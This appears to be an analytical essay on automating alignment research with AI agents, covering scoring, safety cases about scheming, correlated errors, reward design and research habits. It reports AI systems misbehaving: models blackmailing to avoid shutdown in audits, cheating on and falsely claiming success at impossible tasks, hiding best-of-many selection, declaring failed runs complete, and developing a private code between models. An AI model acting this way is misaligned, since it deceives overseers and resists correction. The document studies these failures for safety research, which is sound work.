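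Researchers can score weak-to-strong training only because they already have the correct labels and hide them during training. When people supervise a system that knows more than they do, nobody will have those labels, so developers will have to trust that a method found on smaller models still works. Testing on small models can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. In experiments by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed because the models weren't capable enough, but those methods might work on stronger models.

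Researchers can also score an agent that looks for planted objectives, because they know which objective was trained into the model. However, planting leaves traces that natural objectives may lack, so a higher score may only mean that the agent has got better at recognizing planted objectives.

Evaluations are harder to score. An agent could be rewarded for writing a deception evaluation that gives worse marks to models trained to deceive than to ordinary ones, but the evaluation might not detect deception that arises in some other way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) also points out that agents can make mistakes that people rarely would. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. If other agents then optimized against the faulty evaluation, the flaw would affect all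 their results. Experts could review each evaluation, but not fast enough for training.

A prediction about a future model can be checked only once that model exists. Developers could instead show agents results from older models and train them to predict what newer ones did. This would take few resources, but there have not been many generations of models to learn from, and a pattern that held across them could break when models gain a new ability.

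A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues focus on one question it might answer, how likely the next model is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Developers can't safely find out by watching the model in a setting where it could do serious harm.

Even if researchers later learned whether each model schemes, there would be too few models to grade the estimates. Suppose an assessor gives every new model a 1% chance of scheming. If that estimate is right, the chance that none of the next 20 models schemes is 82%. If the true figure is 5%, the chance is still 36%. Finding no scheming in 20 models would therefore be weak evidence that the assessor was right.

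Conceptual work includes inventing alignment methods that nobody can test yet and working out how an AI system might become dangerous. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people can evaluate such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Some of it becomes testable later. For instance, researchers once discussed deceptive models mostly in theory but can now run experiments on them.

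### The case for starting with scored research

Wen and colleagues argue that automating research that has a measurable outcome is already practical. Time that researchers spend on well-defined problems is time they can't spend on vaguer ones that need human judgement, so giving the well-defined problems to agents would help with both. The bottleneck would then be designing evaluations that agents can hill-climb on without overfitting.

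Research that can be scored may also help with the many alignment tasks that are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criterion for success. People can judge work on these tasks, but unreliably, much as a weak teacher labels data. If agents found a general way to train a strong model on a weak teacher's labels, developers could use it to train agents on fuzzy tasks.

Whether that would work depends on the kind of mistakes people make. If reviewers misjudge a random fifth of research papers, a strong model may detect that those judgements don't fit the rest. If they always overrate well-written papers with a particular flaw, the model can learn that consistent mistake instead of the right rule. The teacher in the study was a small language model, so its errors may not resemble human ones.

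A common objection is that models lack research taste, the ability to pick promising questions. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste only means choosing directions that turn out to succeed, trying many directions may work just as well. This reply is good where a score can identify the successes afterwards, but it doesn't help with conceptual work.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote the weak-to-strong study, argues more broadly in *Alignment is not solved* that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. On this view, they only have to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it well. They could check its work because it would be in their own field and at a level they could follow. The model could then work on aligning a superintelligence.

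Leike lists several areas that already have measures: PGR for weak-to-strong training, automated audits for the behaviour of released models, and automated attacks for control, which means preventing a possibly misaligned model from doing damage. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimize for it, and refining it until it is hard to hack.

Anthropic's audit scores improved greatly during 2025. For example, models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added training data aimed at such behaviour, the measured rate fell to about zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in 2026 the company investigated real incidents in which models attacked outside computer systems, so good audit results don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

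Leike also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although Anthropic spent much of 2025 studying them as part of its work on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. His best guess at why is that the fuzzy tasks with labels were ones where reasoning doesn't help.

Refining a rubric fixes only the problems that someone notices. Suppose a set of research reports contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes the errors they catch.

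| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share that reviewers would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 14% |

The reports would have about 17 errors instead of 100. But reviewers would now find only two or three of the 17, so the reports would look much more reliable than they are.

### How a safety assessment could be convincing and wrong

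Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could end in disaster even if no agent is scheming. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Wen and colleagues likewise expect agents trained only on outcomes to produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest training them to make their work understandable as well.

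Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. False claims like these are easy to catch because the testers know the task is impossible, but nobody has that advantage with a fuzzy research question.

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

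In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, then runs ten tests. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, and a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass all ten about once in 1,000 times, so ten passes lower the developer's estimate to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests share a false assumption that would let a schemer pass every one. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is 17%. Running 90 more tests with the same assumption would leave it at 17%.

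Scientists have shared false assumptions too, but they could usually correct them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, an idea physicists gave up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. That mistake did no great harm in the meantime, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

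### Checking the work or trusting the researcher

People usually judge research by who did it and how, as well as by reading it, so a scientist may accept a colleague's result without repeating the experiment. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it. An outcome reward depends only on the output. If people can't judge an agent's output, they need evidence about the agent itself, such as how its behaviour generalizes from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or what happens inside it.

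Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system than for a colleague. People usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good research, but an AI system may have learned to please its graders.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first. Much of it resembles ordinary science, where people can test an interpretation by making a prediction and running another experiment. Automated researchers could then do a great deal of work on scalable oversight and interpretability, which would help people decide how far to trust agents with conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy human-level researcher won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

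Under this plan, people would still have to judge the safety case for that researcher, which Carlsmith agrees is partly conceptual. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much of that judgement people can do well without AI help.

Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want to automate biology or AI development need to evaluate fuzzy work too. But the methods they develop could arrive too late, after AI development has sped up. Mistakes in biology or AI development may also matter less than mistakes about whether an AI system is safe.

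### Does skill carry over to fuzzy tasks?

If training on scored research also made agents good at fuzzy research, the lack of scores for fuzzy work would matter much less. The best recent evidence comes from METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

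Some of METR's tasks need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded.

Accounts of the evaluation-design results don't quite agree. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Either way, models have improved at designing evaluations but are at best just good enough. Wen and colleagues call this work the bottleneck. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

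OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Factors other than ease of checking also matter. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Such code is usually easier to test than a research idea. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

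The improvement on METR's fuzzy tasks is consistent with skill carrying over, but it could have other causes. Companies also train models on human feedback, and Bowkis and colleagues think this explains why models write well. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so progress in writing is weak evidence about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

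To test directly whether training on scored research improves a model's work on problems that can't be scored automatically, experimenters could train one of two copies of the model further on scored research. Experts would then grade both copies' work on the unscored problems without knowing which copy produced it. The test would work best on questions whose answers the experimenters already knew, because otherwise the trained copy might get higher grades only by being more convincing.

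Training on a closely related task might carry over better. Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the agents will learn to design better tests. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agents will learn to predict bad measurements.

### Are the errors independent?

Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This guards against lucky random seeds, but copies of the same model may repeat the same mistake. A reader commenting on Leike's post argues that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field run by closely related models would lose this protection. The reader adds that fuzzy judgements occur throughout research, even in deciding what to plot, so people can't pick them out and check them separately.

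Agents tend to arrive at similar ideas. In the weak-to-strong study, this happened quickly unless the researchers gave them different directions. Using models from different companies may not add much variety, since almost all the models in Prime Intellect's speedrun study found the same successful ideas.

Having similar ideas doesn't necessarily mean making the same errors. But some of the dataset shortcuts in that study also worked on the second test set, so anyone who counted the two scores as independent evidence would have been too confident in those methods.

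People share errors too, as when metric-learning researchers copied low baseline scores from one another's papers. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is plausible, but none of these works measures whether agents' errors are more strongly correlated than people's, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Existing methods of scalable oversight don't solve the problem of checking safety assessments. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim, and a person can often settle it by judging one disputed step. This suits an argument in which each step follows from the last. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain results, so the person would also have to know how likely those results are to be wrong together.

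### Giving fuzzy work a known answer

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that would make parts of the problem measurable. Most rely on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the agent or its supervisor doesn't:

- Agents could continue real research projects that finished after their training data ended, and experimenters could compare their work with what the researchers did.
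- Non-experts could supervise agents on tasks that experts can judge reliably, which would show how well an oversight method makes up for missing expertise.
- Agents could forecast groups of related events, which would test whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent.
- One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

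Hidden errors have the same weakness as planted objectives. The errors an agent hides on purpose may differ from those agents make by accident, so finding the hidden ones may not be the right target.

Another proposal is to train an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and to reward it according to how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People would then have much less to read and fewer results to combine. But like rewards for reproducing published numbers, this reward would encourage the agent to preserve any mistakes in the original conclusions.

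## Research habits that scores teach and neglect

Training an agent on research that a program can score also teaches it work habits, which it may carry over to research that nobody can score. Such training strengthens a habit only if it raises the expected score before the rollout ends. Training weakens a habit that lowers the score, even if the habit would benefit other researchers. A habit with no effect on the score, such as writing clear notes, may survive from earlier training or fade.

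### When an ablation pays for itself

Suppose an agent has ten training runs in each rollout, and each run that tests a new idea adds an average of 1 point to the final score. An ablation uses one of the ten runs and adds nothing directly. But it reveals a useless part that slows training, and once the agent removes that part, every later idea adds 1.25 points.

| When the agent runs the ablation | Expected score |
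|---|---|
| Never | 10.0 |
| Run 2 | 11.0 |
| Run 4 | 10.5 |
| Run 6 | 10.0 |
| Run 8 | 9.5 |
| Run 10 | 9.0 |

Training on this score would teach the agent to run ablations early and stop running them about halfway through. But readers most need an ablation at the end, because it tests the finished method. If half the rollouts in a GRPO group end with an ablation and nothing else differs, those rollouts get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. Random differences between rollouts would slow this learning but wouldn't reverse it.

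### How GRPO made an agent's ideas safer

When Si and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, the average reward rose on both tasks but the best ideas didn't reliably improve. On the text-prediction task, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds.

The reward formula helps explain this. On that task, an idea's reward was one divided by its loss, or 0 if it crashed. The supplied code would have earned 0.307, and the best recipe from the separate search would have earned 0.318. Avoiding a crash therefore added about 27 times as much reward as improving the supplied code to match that recipe.

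If every idea that ran earned about 0.307, the rise in average reward would mean that the share of ideas that ran went from 63% to 80%. In the first round, GRPO would give an advantage of −1.31 to an idea that crashed, +0.76 to one that changed nothing, and +0.84 to the best recipe.

The model's reasoning quickly became shorter during training, whereas DeepSeek-R1's became longer. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which their system was less able to turn into working code. Two simple ideas came to dominate the model's text-prediction proposals: swapping one method of rescaling activations for another, and averaging the weights from different points in training.

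Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics task. Showing the model earlier ideas and their results didn't clearly help. Rewarding the model for longer output stopped its reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. Penalizing ideas repeated from the previous round kept the proposals varied, but their scores were not much better than in the main experiment. The researchers stopped all three tests early, so longer training might have given different results.

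### Rewarding the best result instead of the average

TTT-Discover, a method by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, gives most of the credit to the best attempts. It also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, favouring those that have led to the highest scores but sometimes choosing ones it has rarely tried. The researchers used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and made 25,600 attempts at each problem, at a cost of about $500. The table compares their results with the best earlier ones as of January 2026.

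| Problem | Better if | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |
| Kernel from a protein-structure model (µs) | Lower | 1,371 | 1,161 |
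| Kernel from a DeepSeek language model (µs) | Lower | 1,654 | 1,669 |
| Programming contest, geometry | Higher | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling | Higher | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set records on six of the nine problems. The researchers then removed parts of the method and repeated the search for the protein-structure kernel, timing the results with their own program.

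| Training | Fastest kernel, starting from earlier solutions (µs) | Fastest kernel, starting from scratch (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the best result | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Raises the average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

When the model could build on earlier solutions, favouring the best result made the fastest kernel 39% quicker than training on the average reward did, but the difference was only 1% when the model started from scratch. The main experiment by Si and colleagues used the average reward and started from the same supplied code every time. In this comparison, which covers only one kernel, that combination barely beat no training.

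Other kernel experiments also suggest that ordinary GRPO is poorly suited to this kind of search. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that GRPO's results peaked after one or two updates and then got worse.

Rewarding only new records can make successes too rare to learn from. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares reward rules on three tasks, using a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result. Rewarding any result above the baseline produced an average score of 0.21, and rewarding only new records produced 0.29. The best rule used a threshold that moved with the results so far, and it produced 1.03.

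Favouring the best result would also reward luck more. A mathematical construction gets the same score every time, but a training run's score depends on its random seed, so an agent could gain by trying methods with erratic results. The objective gives an agent no reason to explain its results, either. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the noise-removal method for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, warned that better scores on such tasks may not lead to new biological insights.

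### Ablations

Agents often run ablations while hill-climbing. In Prime Intellect's August study of the speedrun, the strongest agents repeated their ablations each time they added something to the recipe, and dropped whatever no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new way of rescaling updates had made them useless.

The agents in the weak-to-strong study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues also ran many ablations and removed most of the parts of their methods that did nothing. The methods became more complex at first, but later the scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same.

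In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study of ten alignment failures, by contrast, the agents' methods kept getting more complex. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complex ones scored only slightly better or worse, which suggests some of the additions did nothing. The agents had little reason to remove them, because a simpler method with the same result got the same score.

Models are worse at planning the ablations that readers would want. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) gave models a paper up to the end of its method section, asked for five ablations, and compared these with the paper's own. In a second task, models read a whole paper and suggested missing ablations, which the researchers compared with reviewers' requests. In an updated version of the study, GPT-5.4 found 45% of the expected ablations on average.

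Ten PhD students also tried the first task on one paper each and got an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Each student could choose their paper from a set of 15, which may have helped them. Models were better at suggesting which part to remove than what to replace it with, and often suggested changing a setting instead of replacing an important part.

People also neglect ablations when a better score is enough to get a paper published. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that researchers often credit a new design for gains that came from tuning. Melis and colleagues, for example, found that an old language model design beat newer ones when all were tuned equally.

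### Negative results

Failed experiments are useful to an agent that still has time to try again. In the speedrun study, the stronger agents went back to failed ideas whenever the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had given up on, and Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped together even though each did harm alone. Returning to one old idea late in the search saved Fable 31 steps. Weaker agents treated their own bugs as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of a scaling mistake in its own code.

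Sharing failures can also raise a team's score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave their agents a forum for posting both good and bad results. When they removed it from a search on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be luck.

Agents report failures less reliably to people outside the search. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) describes an evaluation called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their logs show that they knew they had done it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators corrected for this selection.

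*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a study of ten models working in Claude Code. In that study, 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message saying the work was complete. Another survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, none of which passed verification.

Agents will report negative results if the task calls for a paper, though not necessarily well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as important findings, though the tests were too small to support those conclusions. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of running better experiments.

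In the 2018 paper *Winner's Curse?*, D. Sculley and colleagues made a similar complaint about human researchers. They argued that the focus on beating earlier results had allowed progress to outpace rigour, and recommended that papers report at least one case in which the new method doesn't help.

### Explanations

Understanding why something failed can also raise an agent's score. During the speedrun study, Kimi K3 tried the optimizer SOAP and got a very high loss of 4.79. K3 reproduced the problem on a tiny artificial task and found that the updates pointed in almost entirely the wrong direction. Resetting one of the optimizer's running averages reduced the loss to 3.57. The Muon recipe reached 3.31, so K3 still dropped SOAP, but with better evidence. A search guided only by final scores would have rejected SOAP after the first run without finding the bug.

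An explanation for readers has to match the experiments, and agents do badly at this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote a paper on each of 15 open research problems. A language model judge passed 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. The number depends on the judge, since a second judge passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30.

The most common problem was that the paper didn't match the work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different run, experiment or measure. For example, a paper might give the accuracy of one model as the accuracy of another. Such a mistake wouldn't affect an outcome reward based on the experiment itself, so training on that reward wouldn't correct it.

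Clear writing doesn't affect such a reward either. The experts who graded the two papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave them 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity and found it hard to tell which results mattered.

### Habits from prompting and habits from training

Most of this evidence comes from agents that were following instructions and whose weights didn't change during the research. Prime Intellect told its agents to keep beating their best result, and the agents ran ablations because these helped. They had learned the habit in earlier training, which included a lot of human writing and may have included scored research. These studies therefore can't show whether training on scores makes ablations more common.

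Si and colleagues did change a model's weights, but each rollout contained only one idea and one experiment. An ablation was never worth running, because no later run could use its result. The results show that training can make a model's ideas safer and more repetitive, but they don't show what a model would learn from longer projects.

Researchers could test this directly by training an agent on rollouts with many experiments and counting its ablations before and after training. If the agent learns what the score rewards, early ablations should become more common and final ones rarer. Researchers could also compare how often the agent admits failures in its reports.

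### Making neglected habits pay

Chen, Wen and Kirchner required agents to explain their work to get a score. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper giving its reasons, the training objective, the data and at least five references. The system then froze the paper. A monitor rejected the paper if it didn't match the code or left out anything a reader would need to repeat the work.

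Freezing the paper guards against invented justifications for a single experiment, but it works less well when the agents try about 150 methods and people look mainly at the winner. One method will score highest even if all 150 justifications are wrong, and its paper will then look like a successful prediction. Some papers did predict how a method would generalize, but the score didn't depend on whether those predictions came true.

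A scorer could reward the agent for predicting its own results. Before each experiment, the agent would state the probability that its change will help:

prediction reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the change helps and 0 if it doesn't. For an idea with a 30% chance of helping, an honest forecast earns 0.79 on average. But an agent that deliberately breaks the code and predicts failure earns 1, so this reward would favour pointless experiments.

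To prevent that, the scorer could choose the experiment. After the agent submits its method, the scorer would remove one part at random and compare the drop in score with the drop the agent predicted. In the ten-run example, a final ablation would then be worthwhile if better predictions earned the agent more than the point it gives up. The test takes at least one extra run per rollout, and more if the part's effect is smaller than the noise between seeds.

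Another option is to test whether a reader can use the explanation. A second agent, the reader, would try to improve a different model, once with the write-up and once without. If it reached 75% accuracy with the write-up and 70% without, the writer would earn 5 points. The reader might succeed just by copying the settings, so it should also have to predict what happens when part of the method changes. The reader's weights should stay fixed, because a writer and reader that train together can develop a private code, as the two models that explained activations did.

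Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers in a paper back to the agent's result files. In their hand-checked sample, 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were correctly traceable. But it certified only 23% of all the claims, and people could trace most of the others, so penalizing every uncertified number would punish a lot of honest reporting. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files would be worse, because that check accepted 87–95% of the numbers that came from the wrong source.

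The system can record every experiment automatically, so publishing complete logs doesn't depend on the agent's habits. Prime Intellect has published such logs for its speedrun agents. Readers can then count how many attempts led to a result and judge how much of it might be luck. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest using such logs to train future agents and to save researchers from repeating failures. The logs need to include the code as well as the scores. Otherwise, an agent trained on the record of Grok's two failures would learn to avoid a technique that works.
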